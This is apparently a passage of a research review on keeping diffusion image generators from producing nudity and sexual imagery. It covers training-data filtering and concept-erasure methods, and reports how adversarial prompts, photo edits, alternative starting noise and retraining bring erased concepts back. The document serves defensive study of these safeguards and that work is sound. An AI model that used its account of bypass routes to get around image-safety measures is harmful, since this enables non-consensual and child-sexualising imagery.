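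For users who could only write prompts, the filter made success less likely but did not prevent it. They needed 7 to 12 requests for a 95% chance of at least one success, only a few more than with the unfiltered models. This corresponds to a success rate of very roughly 35% to 22% per request. However, the request count understates the filter's effect. With ordinary requests, the average perceived age of the people in successful pictures rose from between 7 and 8 to about 15, so many of the pictures showed teenagers, who are hard to tell from young adults.

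Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives no protection against people who hold the model's weights, since further training can restore what the filter removed. They reached the same conclusion for a perfect filter, which they simulated by testing an older Stable Diffusion model on a cartoon character created after the model was trained. About a hundred requests failed to produce the character, but the model could produce it after further training. A perfect filter might therefore be quite useful on a hosted model, but no available detector is close to perfect.

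### What a 94% detector leaves behind

Suppose that 1% of a billion training pictures belong to the unwanted class. A detector that finds 94% of these 10 million pictures leaves 600,000 in the data. If the class makes up 7% of the pictures, as children do in CC3M, it leaves 4.2 million. Against the 200 to 600 pictures that Verma and colleagues estimated for a single face or style, even the smaller number looks like plenty. (A whole class of images is more varied than one face, so the comparison is rough.)

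But *No Safe Dose* found that, for a fixed amount of training, the share of unsafe pictures matters more than their number, so the raw count may be the wrong measure. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures in the training data, 20.6% of the output was unsafe when the collection held 8 million pictures and 26.2% when it held 1 million. In a collection of a billion pictures, 600,000 is 0.06%.

The filtered datasets in the child study were much less clean than that. The researchers estimate that pictures of children still made up about 0.6% of the filtered CC3M and 2% of the filtered LAION-Face. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well on larger datasets, and users did need fewer requests with the larger LAION-Face. But LAION-Face had both more leftover pictures and a higher share of them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the share. If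 the share matters rather than the number, a 94% detector might protect a very large model better than these results suggest, at least when the unwanted class is already rare before filtering. Recombination would still limit the benefit.

### Filtering nudity or filtering children

Filtering nudity out of the training data, as Stability AI did, could protect both adults and children, whereas filtering out images of children does nothing for adults. Filtering out nudity could also help when a user uploads a photograph, because the model would still have to generate the nude body. That is a reasonable inference, but these experiments tested only generation from text, not editing.

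Pictures of people in underwear or swimwear may well pass a nudity filter, and a model trained on them learns enough to sexualise someone without showing nudity. A developer could go further and remove all pictures of people from the training data. According to Creţu and colleagues, the developers of one early model did this and then could not get it to produce a person. Few people would want such a model as a general image generator.

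Narrower filters also damage harmless pictures, and the usual quality scores can fail to reflect this. In the child study, an overall measure of image quality barely changed, but the researchers found problems with particular subjects. The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing playgrounds and more often drew women as paintings or in other unrealistic styles. Both filtered models drew mothers who looked older. A more selective filter fixed some of these problems but created others.

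The same caution applies to filtering out nudity. *No Safe Dose* reports no measurable loss of quality from filtering, but it relied on broad scores of this kind and discarded only 1.2% of the pictures. Stability AI discarded far more, and its model had trouble generating ordinary people. A classifier that reacts to bare skin probably also removes pictures of swimmers, dancers and athletes, which help a model learn how limbs and torsos fit together. Developers who filter strictly would need to test separately how well their models generate such subjects.

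## Experiments on erasing nudity from a model's weights

Unlike a stricter data filter, concept erasure does not require a developer to train the model again. Some versions of it take only seconds.

### Reversing the guidance

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, the starting point for many later methods. The method needs only the concept's name, not training pictures, because the developer computes the training targets from the original model.

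The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. The copy in training partly denoises a picture of the concept. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in this unfinished picture twice, once with the concept's name and once with a blank in its place. The target for the other copy is

target = unconditional prediction − η × (conditional prediction − unconditional prediction)

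This is the guidance formula with a minus sign, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Training adjusts the second copy until its prediction for the concept's name matches the target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as the average squared difference between the prediction and the target.

In the earlier example, the model predicts 0.20 without the request and 0.30 with it, so the target is 0.10 at η = 1 and −0.10 at η = 3. Ordinary guidance then amplifies the reversal. If the unconditional prediction stays at 0.20 and g is 7.5, the final prediction at η = 1 is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 from the original model.

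The effect of erasure also depends on which weights are trained. Training only the cross-attention layers ties the erasure to particular words in the prompt, which suits an artist's name. But a model may generate nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so Gandikota and colleagues trained the other layers of the image network instead. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) mostly uses the cross-attention version, on the grounds that the broader one can badly damage the model's ability to generate other concepts.

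The main test used I2P, a public set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts. Version 2.0, which Stability AI had completely retrained on filtered data using 150,000 processor-hours, produced 417. The erased version of 1.4, made with 1,000 short training steps, produced 134.

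Stronger erasure removed a little more nudity but made ordinary objects much harder to recognise. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but the drop in a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%. Erasure could also be superficial. A model trained not to produce churches mainly left out features such as crosses, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54% of its pictures, compared with 74% before erasure.

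Gandikota and colleagues nevertheless described the removal as permanent and wrote that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The claim is fair as a comparison with an output checker, which a user can remove. But their tests used ordinary prompts, not prompts designed to bring the concept back.

### Solving for new weights

The other early family of methods calculates the new weights directly. Cross-attention multiplies each encoded word by two matrices of weights. One helps to decide which parts of the picture the word affects, and the other decides what it contributes there. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace each old matrix W_old with the matrix W that minimises

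sum over erased words of |Wc − v*|² + sum over preserved words of |Wp − W_old p|²

Here c is the encoding of a word to erase, v* is the output it should have from now on, and p is the encoding of a word to preserve. For nudity, v* is the old output for an empty prompt, so the word should have about as much effect as no word at all. A standard formula gives the minimum:

W = (Σ v* cᵀ + Σ W_old p pᵀ) × (Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

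The whole edit takes less than a minute.

A small example shows how an edit like this can go wrong. Suppose each encoded word is a pair of numbers and W_old is the identity matrix, which returns every word unchanged. The word to erase is c = (1, 0), and its new output should be (0, 0). The word to preserve is p = (0.6, 0.8), a neighbour that partly overlaps with c.

Sending (1, 0) to zero forces the first column of W to be zero. To return p unchanged, 0.8 times the second column must then equal (0.6, 0.8), so the second column is (0.75, 1):

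W = [[0, 0.75], [0, 1]]

Both errors are zero, so the method has succeeded completely by its own measure. However, the input (0, 1) has no overlap with c, and the new layer still changes it. The old layer returned (0, 1), but the new one returns (0.75, 1), which has a large component in the erased direction. To preserve the neighbour, the new layer has to rebuild the neighbour's missing first number from its second, and it does the same for every other input whose second number is not zero.

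The full method reduces this effect. Its supplement, *Unified Concept Editing* (2024), adds terms that preserve every basic direction of the encoding, partly because the formula may otherwise have no solution. In the example, these terms push W to keep (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged. If they count as much as the other terms, the leak for (0, 1) drops from 0.75 to 0.13, but the erased word keeps 0.55 of its old effect. If they count a tenth as much, the erased word keeps only 0.13 of its old effect, but the leak is 0.56.

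Real encodings have hundreds of numbers, which leaves more room to separate words. But words close in meaning still overlap, and the theorem by Wang and colleagues implies that no formula can remove the conflict entirely.

In a comparison on the I2P prompts, Unified Concept Editing reduced detected nudity by 49% and Erased Stable Diffusion reduced it by 64%. The earlier paper on Erased Stable Diffusion had reported an 83% reduction with the same prompts and detector, which suggests that scores in this field depend on other details of the test.

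Covering every word related to nudity requires many erasures, and the damage to the model's other images accumulates. Researchers usually measure this damage with two scores on everyday captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs. FID compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of a reference set, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and higher is better. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists' names, FID rose only from 14.5 to 15.1 and the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 30.1. With 500 names, FID rose to 72.4 and the CLIP score fell to 21.1.

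### Training against the attacker

Adversarial prompts defeated these early methods. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 142 nudity prompts from I2P. Erased Stable Diffusion produced nudity for 14% of the ordinary prompts, but for between 26% and 80% of the prompts from three automated attacks. The early methods break the link between a name and a kind of picture, but the image network may still be able to draw that picture from another input.

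Researchers responded with adversarial training, which puts an attack inside the erasure procedure. An inner search looks for the input that best revives the concept in the current model. An outer update then changes the weights so that this input no longer works. The training alternates between the two, because closing one way back may leave others open. Put as a formula, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

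erasure error at c*(θ) + γ × change in ordinary pictures

where c*(θ) is the input that best revives the concept under the weights θ, and γ sets how much ordinary pictures count.

AdvUnlearn, one of the best-known methods of this kind, builds on Erased Stable Diffusion and adds a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on a set of harmless prompts. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* reports that AdvUnlearn's developers tried erasing in different parts of the model and found that erasing in the text encoder protected best against attacks. RACE and STEREO also use an inner search but change the image network.

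The inner search takes a lot of computation because judging exactly how well a candidate revives the concept would require averaging over many noise patterns and noise levels at every step. AdvUnlearn instead uses one new random sample per step, and RACE reuses a single sample throughout. Yin and colleagues show that these shortcuts produce candidates that represent the concept poorly, so the model trains against weaker attacks than it may later face.

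The paper's own method, S-GRACE, keeps the single sample but also requires each candidate to stay close in meaning to the concept, as measured by the original text encoder. The update trains only the text encoder. It moves the candidates away from the concept while limiting how far they drift from their former meaning, and it preserves the meaning of a set of harmless prompts. The procedure takes four minutes. Without the requirement that candidates stay close to the concept, the success rate of one attack rises from 13% to 74%.

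Yin and colleagues compared the methods on the same 142 prompts, with one picture for each:

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity, ordinary prompts | Nudity, three attacks | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 92% | 100% | 31.3 | 14.1 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 14% | 26–80% | 30.1 | 14.4 |
| RACE | 5% | 20–49% | 29.4 | 16.1 |
| STEREO | 4% | 8–31% | 30.2 | 15.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8% | 17–21% | 29.3 | 15.0 |
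| S-GRACE | 2% | 6–15% | 29.4 | 15.0 |

Adversarial training clearly helps. The ranking of the best methods is less certain, because a 15% rate measured on 142 pictures has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Even the best method fails often enough that someone who keeps trying could get past it. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to an attack that targets the encoded request instead of its words.

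### The price of robustness

All four adversarially trained versions in the table match their prompts less well than the original model. This is partly a choice, since a developer can always make a model more robust by damaging it further. When Yin and colleagues removed the term in their method that protects harmless prompts, the success rate of the attack they used for this test fell to zero, but FID rose from 15 to 87 and the CLIP score fell from 29.4 to 16.7. They observe that a model which can't generate coherent images is "trivially robust", so an attack success rate near zero means little without a quality score.

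FID and the CLIP score are averages, so as with data filtering, a good score can hide damage to the model's images of particular subjects, such as swimmers or nursing mothers.

Erasure also seems to work less well on concepts that are harder to define. S-GRACE's failure rate, averaged over ordinary prompts and attacks, was 9% for nudity, 23% for violence and 51% for illegal activity. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the more complex meanings of violence and illegal activity. Sexualised pictures of clothed people may well be closer to violence than to nudity in how hard they are to define, but these experiments can't show whether they are harder to erase, because NudeNet detects only exposed body parts.

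### Making two kinds of prompt look the same

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also retrains only the text encoder, but without searching for attacks. A language model wrote 50 explicit prompts and five harmless counterparts for each, giving 250 pairs. A second, small network, the discriminator, learns to classify prompts as explicit or harmless from their encodings, while the text encoder learns to make the two kinds indistinguishable. Another term in the training loss keeps the encodings of the harmless prompts close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds.

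The reasoning is that if the image network receives the same kind of input for both sorts of prompt, it has to draw the same kind of picture. Farashah and colleagues turn this into a bound:

nudity rate on explicit prompts ≤ nudity rate on harmless prompts + d/2

The quantity d/2 is the largest gap that any classifier in a chosen family can find between the two groups of encodings. For example, if the best classifier labels 60% of the explicit prompts as explicit, but also 55% of the harmless ones, the gap is 5 percentage points. With that gap, if harmless prompts lead to nudity 1% of the time, explicit prompts can do so at most 6% of the time.

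This result is sound, but its bound applies only to the average over a given population of explicit prompts. It does not cover the unusual prompts outside that population that an attacker looks for. The true gap is also hard to know, because a developer can only test particular classifiers. Farashah and colleagues found that their training made the two groups harder to separate in every layer of the encoder, which supports the explanation but does not guarantee a particular rate.

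The method did well in tests all the same. On three published sets of adversarial prompts, the average success rate against Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 92.6% to 1.1%. AdvUnlearn scored 1.4%, but its pictures matched their prompts less well, with a CLIP score of 29.2 against 30.7 for TEA. (The original model scored 31.5.)

TEA and S-GRACE both leave the image network unchanged, so it can still draw nudity, and the protection depends entirely on the component that reads the request. This limitation matters most once the weights are public, and Farashah and colleagues leave open whether their block survives further training.

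### Rotating or thinning the weights

Methods that calculate the new weights directly have also improved. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* that Unified Concept Editing does needless damage because it changes the weights in too many ways. They treat each column of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction. In a small experiment on pictures of cats, halving the length of every arrow had almost no effect. Rotating all the arrows together changed what the model drew, and rotating each one separately ruined the pictures.

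They therefore allow only a common rotation (or reflection) of the whole layer:

W = Q × W_old, where QᵀQ = I

The condition on Q preserves every length and every angle between arrows. A standard calculation finds the Q that best moves the erased concept towards a harmless substitute while leaving other concepts in place. However, a rotation redirects without deleting anything. In the two-dimensional example, the new layer could still produce every output of the old one, given the right input.

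This may help explain why the method needed an adversarial step. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the plain version still produced nudity for 12% of one set of adversarial prompts and 5% of another. With the adversarial step, these rates fell to 1% and 0%, and the CLIP score fell from 26.3 to 26.1. In the same comparison, AdvUnlearn reached 0% on both sets, but with a CLIP score of 24.1.

Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*, start from a different weakness. Unified Concept Editing works less well on larger models, and they suspect that it spreads tiny changes over too many weights. The two kinds of cross-attention matrix contain 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model from 2023. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty to the quantity that Unified Concept Editing minimises:

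λ × the sum of the absolute values of all the weights in W

SPACE penalizes the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero and concentrates the change in the rest. In the larger models, it sets 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights to zero. With this penalty, no single formula gives the solution, so SPACE repeats a simple update up to 1,000 times, which takes less than two minutes.

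On I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion XL produced 61 images with nudity, compared with 37 after Unified Concept Editing and 16 after SPACE. When Novello and Tonello raised λ from 0.025 to 0.04 on a community-made variant of the same model, the number of images with nudity fell from 48 to 19, but a measure of how much harmless pictures had changed nearly tripled.

SPACE can also remove more than its target. When Novello and Tonello used it to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion XL, a classifier recognised Picasso's style in 58% of the pictures generated from prompts for it, down from 100%. Unified Concept Editing left Picasso's style at 98% but barely erased Van Gogh's. As in the worked example, erasing one concept conflicts with preserving a similar one.

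### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. Many current generators have no separate cross-attention layers to edit. A single-stream transformer joins the encoded words and the pieces of the picture into one sequence and processes both with the same weights. Qwen-Image-2.0 also combines its inputs in one sequence.

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, applied the older methods to such a model, Z-Image Turbo, which has 6 billion weights. The model then produced visual noise, because changing the shared weights to suppress a word also damaged its ability to generate images. Removing a word's influence from the network's attention worked for plain requests, but small changes to the wording restored the concept.

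Their solution applies the change in weights only to the words:

picture pieces: output = input × W
words: output = input × (W + ΔW)

They train ΔW with the target from Erased Stable Diffusion, adapted to flow matching. Two further loss terms reduce attention to the erased word and keep harmless pictures the same. The balance between erasing and preserving adjusts automatically during training, with preservation given more weight in the next step if harmless pictures change by more than a set tolerance.

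On the full I2P set, Z-Erase reduced NudeNet's detections from 649 to 161. Unified Concept Editing, which also needed the new framework to run on this model, reduced them slightly further, to 157. But Z-Erase was the better method overall because it kept the CLIP score at 31.3, down from 31.5, while Unified Concept Editing cut it to 21.7.

Adversarial prompts were a bigger problem. The table below compares the Z-Erase results with those of the other recent methods. Each range covers the results for the different attacks or sets of adversarial prompts in one study.

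| Method | Base model | Attack success before erasure | After erasure | CLIP score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-GRACE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 6–15% | 31.3 → 29.4 |
| TEA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 86–98% | 0–2% | 31.5 → 30.7 |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure, with adversarial step | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 63–98% | 0–1% | 26.3 → 26.1 |
| SPACE, strong setting | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 60–98% | 6–25% | – |
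| TEA | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 38–47% | 5–11% | 32.3 → 31.1 |
| Z-Erase | Z-Image Turbo | 82–97% | 25–43% | 31.5 → 31.3 |

Results are worse on newer models. TEA removed about 99% of the successful attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but about 82% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a model from 2024. Z-Erase removed between 56% and 73% on Z-Image Turbo. Nudity may be harder to erase from newer generators because they process language better and share more weights between words and pictures. Researchers have also had less time to work on these models, so the gap may narrow.

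For the other three methods, the attack results cover only the old models. Yin and colleagues tested S-GRACE on Stable Diffusion XL with ordinary prompts rather than attacks, and the nudity rate fell from 11% to 5%. Sun and colleagues extended their method to FLUX.1 dev, a transformer model from 2024, and showed that it can remove nudity there too. TEA's retrained encoders also lowered attack success on FLUX.1 dev without further training, which is encouraging for developers who reuse a text encoder in several models.

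### Why the scores disagree

The table is a poor guide to which method is best because results for the same method vary between studies. Three of these studies tested AdvUnlearn, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attacks against it succeeded 17% to 21% of the time in the tests by Yin and colleagues, about 1% to 2% in those by Farashah and colleagues, and 0% in those by Sun and colleagues.

One likely reason is that the attacks differ. The main comparison by Farashah and colleagues uses adversarial prompts that other researchers had already published, while at least one of the attacks that Yin and colleagues tested uses the model itself to work out its prompts. Tailored attacks can be much more effective. GLoCE, another erasure method, let through only 3% of the published prompts, but Farashah and colleagues report that a tailored attack succeeded 38% of the time against it and 4% of the time against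 TEA.

The studies also count nudity differently. The detector NudeNet gives each detection a confidence score, and researchers choose the minimum score that counts. Yin and colleagues used 0.45, while Sun and colleagues used 0.6. The higher minimum makes the same pictures look safer because fewer detections count.

Tailored attacks give a better estimate of the risk for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can compute prompts to attack it. An attacker using a hosted model usually has to guess prompts or reuse ones that worked elsewhere, so the lower figures may be more accurate for hosted models.

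### Erasing the person instead of the nudity

A developer could instead try to erase the likenesses of particular people, which works surprisingly well for celebrities. Sun and colleagues removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 4.3 seconds. A face-recognition program then identified them in 3% of the pictures meant to show them, down from 99%. It still identified 94% of another 100 celebrities who had not been erased, down from 98%. In the same test, Unified Concept Editing, another erasure method, left 59% of the erased celebrities recognisable.

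As with nudity, celebrity identities were harder to erase from the newer architecture. When Jiang and colleagues erased 50 celebrities from Z-Image Turbo, a classifier's accuracy in identifying them fell only from 34% to 24%.

Erasing names could help protect actors and politicians, who are frequent targets, without blocking nude art or medical pictures. But it would also stop people from making harmless pictures of them, including satire, and it does nothing when the likeness comes from an uploaded photograph.

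## Experiments on image inputs and other routes that bypass the words

Most erasure methods change how a model responds to certain words. But the starting noise also shapes every image, as does the uploaded photograph when a user is editing one. Either can lead the model to produce nudity even if the prompt doesn't contain the erased words.

### When the picture carries the information

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, used cartoon characters to demonstrate the problem. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which various methods had erased a character, such as Pikachu, and used them to edit AI-generated pictures of that character. The instructions, such as to add sunglasses, did not name the character, so they did not trigger the block.

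They scored each result by its similarity to the character's name, averaged over ten characters. For pictures generated from text, Erased Stable Diffusion lowered the score from 0.301 to 0.227, and AdvUnlearn to 0.166. For edited pictures, the two methods scored 0.306 and 0.310, against 0.308 for the unmodified model. AdvUnlearn blocked prompts much better than Erased Stable Diffusion but gave no protection against edits.

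Newer editing models have the same weakness. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured which inputs influence the picture as it forms in the FLUX.1 models. When FLUX.1 generates from text, the prompt has most of its influence in the first three steps. After that, the parts of the picture mostly refine one another. When the editing version, FLUX.1 Kontext, changes an uploaded picture, that picture is the main influence for most of the process and the written instruction has a smaller effect.

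The paper then tests existing erasure methods on both the text-to-image and editing versions. With 1,039 adversarial prompts, the text-to-image model produced 449 pictures with nudity, and the technique behind Erased Stable Diffusion cut this to 193. In the editing test, where the input pictures were AI-made and already showed nudity, the unmodified editor returned 402 pictures with nudity. The same technique and Unified Concept Editing each reduced this only to 397. Erasure worked better when the input pictures came from the milder I2P prompts, where the best weight-changing method lowered the count from 175 to 94.

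The input images in these tests already showed nudity, so the model only had to leave it in place. In a typical case of NCII, the input is a photograph of a clothed person, and the model has to invent a body that the photograph does not show. The request for that usually has to come from the instruction, so a block tied to words may work better in that case than it did in these tests. It may still work worse than in tests without a photograph, because the photograph already supplies the person, the pose and the lighting, leaving less for the words to specify.

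### Steering away and removal

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two things that an erasure method may do. It may steer the model away from the concept, so that a request for a church no longer leads to churches, although the model could still draw one. Or it may make pictures of churches less likely in themselves, whatever the request. The difference is easier to see if one splits the model's behaviour into two factors:

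probability of a picture, given the request ∝ probability of the picture × probability of the request, given the picture

Steering the model away from a concept changes the factor that links the prompt to the picture, which guidance exaggerates. Removing the concept lowers the probability of the picture itself. An input photograph or a starting noise can lead the model to the picture without relying on the link to the prompt, so in principle only removal protects against these routes.

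The clearest example of removal is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept. A related method, the task vector, trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

Ordinary prompts can't show which of the two has happened, because either way the model draws something else. A diffusion model draws a coherent picture even from nonsense text, so the absence of a church proves little. Lu and colleagues therefore tried to bring the concept back in erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by other methods. They computed special text inputs, had the erased model finish a picture that the original model had begun, and added extra randomness during generation. The table shows how often a classifier then recognised the erased concept, and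 how often it recognised unrelated concepts when the model was prompted for them.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Computed text inputs | Half-finished picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4% | 71% | 62% | 22% | 75% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, cross-attention only | 4% | 66% | 55% | 31% | 71% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, whole image network | 1% | 32% | 37% | 28% | 70% |
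| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 21% | 1% | 53% |
| Task vector | 2% | 6% | 6% | 11% | 60% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 52% |

All six methods appear to work on ordinary prompts. The other tests show that Unified Concept Editing and both versions of Erased Stable Diffusion mostly steer the model away from the target concept instead of removing it. Gradient ascent comes closest to removing the concept, but it also does the most damage to unrelated concepts.

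Giving the erased model a half-finished picture from the original model is a diagnostic test rather than a realistic attack, since anyone who can run the original model doesn't need the erased one. The test revealed a weakness in STEREO, whose adversarial training had made it resistant to computed text. When the original model had done the first 10 of 50 steps, the erased model often completed the concept anyway.

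The images that replace the erased concept give another clue. As the researchers increased the strength of the erasure, models edited with gradient ascent or the task vector tended to converge on one consistent substitute, closely related to the erased concept. Erased Stable Diffusion produced more varied images, much as if the prompt were blank. This fits the theory, because a model that still responds to the prompt but can't generate the concept should generate something related to it.

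The task vector resisted computed text but still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* when the researchers covered part of the painting, so the division is not clean. The study covers ten objects and three art styles, but not nudity. Removing nudity in this stronger sense could well do more damage to the model's other images than removing chainsaws, because naked bodies share so much with clothed ones.

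### What a starting noise can prove

If no randomness is added during generation, the prompt and starting noise determine the picture. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) therefore considered a picture forgotten only if no plausible starting noise would make the model produce it. They studied nine erasure methods and six concepts, including nudity, by working backwards from existing pictures to the noise that would generate them.

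For every concept and every method they tried on it, they found starting noise that rebuilt the pictures well. To judge whether this noise was plausible, they compared it with the noise that they recovered in the same way from ordinary photographs:

relative distance = distance of the erased pictures' noise from random noise / distance of the ordinary pictures' noise from random noise

A value of 1 means the erased pictures are just as plausible as any others, and a successful erasure should give a high value. The highest was 2.49, for a model with parachutes supposedly erased. Many values were close to those of the unmodified model, and a few were below 1. For each picture in a smaller set, the researchers found at least ten quite different starting noises, so a developer could not solve the problem by blocking a list of bad ones.

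The procedure needs the model's weights and the finished picture, so it gives an attacker nothing they do not already have. It also works to some extent on pictures that clearly are not memories. When Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a photograph of a church into small squares and shuffled them, the model could still roughly reproduce the scrambled picture, although the reconstruction was poorer and the noise less plausible. Their experiment therefore partly measured the network's general ability to reproduce images.

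"Plausible" also doesn't mean users will come across this noise. The starting grid in Stable Diffusion 1.4 holds 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 random numbers. Any one typical grid is about as likely as any other, but the chance of drawing that particular one is practically zero, as with a particular order of a shuffled pack of cards. The study shows that the model can still produce the erased pictures, which is a separate matter from how often an ordinary user would get one.

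### The same prompt with a different start

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, September 2026) ran 200 prompts related to nudity through erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, first with the one starting noise that the benchmark prescribes and then with 20 random ones. It did not search for special words or noise. An image counted as a failure if Open-NSFW2, a program that detects sexual images, scored it above 0.5.

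The important figure is how often prompts that appeared safe with the prescribed noise led to nudity with other noise, which the paper calls re-emergence. The rate was 7% for Erased Stable Diffusion, 4% for ACE and 25% for Unified Concept Editing. It was highest, at 55%, for Forget-Me-Not, an early method that failed on 152 of the 200 prompts even with the prescribed noise.

At 7%, a user who tries one of these "safe" prompts 20 times would get 1.4 pictures with nudity on average. Tests with one picture per prompt, which are common in this field, are therefore unreliable for identifying safe prompts. They can still estimate the overall failure rate fairly well. Erased Stable Diffusion failed on 14% of the pictures with the prescribed noise and on 12.75% of those with random noise.

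### Training on the noise that fails

Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the problem to how erasure methods use their training updates. A developer can make only a limited number of updates before the model's other pictures get worse. Most methods draw starting noise at random for each update, so once the erasure has begun to work, many updates use noise that no longer produces the concept.

Their remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, leaves the erasure method itself alone and changes only the noise it trains on. For each update, the procedure draws 20 starting noises and lets the current model make a picture from each. A nudity detector gives every picture a score between 0 and 1. Each noise then gets the weight

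weight = its score / (average score of all 20 + a very small constant)

and the model trains on the four with the highest weights. Suppose one picture scores 0.9, another 0.3 and the other 18 score zero. The average is 0.06, so the first noise counts about 15 times as much as it would in ordinary training and the second about 5 times. Because the model changes with every update, the procedure scores new noise each time and keeps looking for what still fails. (The small constant prevents a division by zero when nothing does.)

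| Erasure method | Failures in 4,000 pictures, before → after | Re-emergence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 510 → 201 | 7% → 2% |
| ACE | 491 → 60 | 4% → 0.5% |
| RECELER | 693 → 326 | 12% → 6% |
| EAP | 1,142 → 638 | 25% → 10% |

The NudeNet detector guided the training, but a different program judged the results, and human raters broadly agreed with that program. This makes it less likely that the models just learned to evade NudeNet. Picture quality, measured by FID, improved for two of the methods and worsened for the other two, most clearly for EAP, where FID rose from 16.7 to 17.8.

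Failures also became less common on three newer base models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 dev. The researchers do not claim to prevent every failure, because very rare starting noises may never appear in training or testing.

### Pairing nude pictures with clothed ones

Other defences act directly on the visual content. SafeGen, a 2024 method, was designed to stop a model from producing explicit images whatever the prompt. It retrained the layers through which parts of an image influence one another and left unchanged the layers that connect the image to the prompt.

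Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, go further by showing the model what it should draw instead. They matched 109 nude images with versions in which an editing program had added clothing and kept the person, the pose and the scene. Training starts by mixing noise into the nude picture:

noisy picture = α × nude picture + σ × noise

Here α and σ set the proportions of picture and noise. Ordinary training would ask the network to predict the noise that went in. VisualErase asks for a different answer, namely the "noise" that would have to come out for the clothed picture to remain:

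target = (noisy picture − α × clothed picture) / σ

For example, one number in the grid might be 0.8 in the nude picture and 0.2 in the clothed one. With α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and a noise value of 0.5, the noisy value is 0.64 + 0.30 = 0.94. The target is (0.94 − 0.16) / 0.6 = 1.30 instead of the real noise value, 0.5. A network that predicts 1.30 will estimate the clean value as (0.94 − 0.6 × 1.30) / 0.8 = 0.2, the value in the clothed picture. Where the two pictures agree, the target is the real noise, so the network is not trained to change those values.

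The network must match this target both with the picture's description and with a blank one. The second requirement weakens the dependence on words. In a test with Van Gogh's style, a text-free attack succeeded 66% of the time after training only with descriptions, 2% after training only with blanks, and 0% after training with both. A further term preserves the model's original behaviour on the clothed pictures. For nudity, the method changes only a tenth of the weights outside the cross-attention layers, choosing those that matter most for the target.

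Xiang and colleagues tested the result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against six text-based attacks and one that uses no text. Their judge counted an attack as successful only if explicit anatomy was recognisable. The last column gives the results with NudeNet alone as the judge.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Text-based attacks | Text-free recovery | Text-free recovery, NudeNet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
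| Unmodified | 4–71% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 1–47% | 39.0% | 86.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0–49% | 44.9% | 92.4% |
| STEREO | 0–1% | 47.5% | 97.5% |
| VisualErase | 0–0.1% | 0% | 19.5% |

STEREO's row shows the gap between text and image defenses most clearly. The method stopped nearly every text-based attack, but text-free recovery worked about as well on it as on a model with no erasure. VisualErase blocked both kinds of attack with a moderate loss of quality, as FID rose from 14.0 to 15.5 and the CLIP score didn't change.

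How much to trust the zero result depends on the judge. The researchers checked pictures that NudeNet had flagged and found armour, puppets, male torsos and blurred shapes, so 19.5% is probably too high. Their own judge errs in the other direction: on 83 hand-labelled pictures, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 that showed explicit anatomy. It also doesn't count underwear or suggestive poses, so its standard is too narrow for NCII. Nor does it count anything under a strong blur, which VisualErase sometimes produces instead of clothes.

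The test was also fairly small. A result of zero in 118 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. The text-free attack comes from the same research group as the defence, so attempts by others to break the model would be useful.

### Erasing a concept in its context

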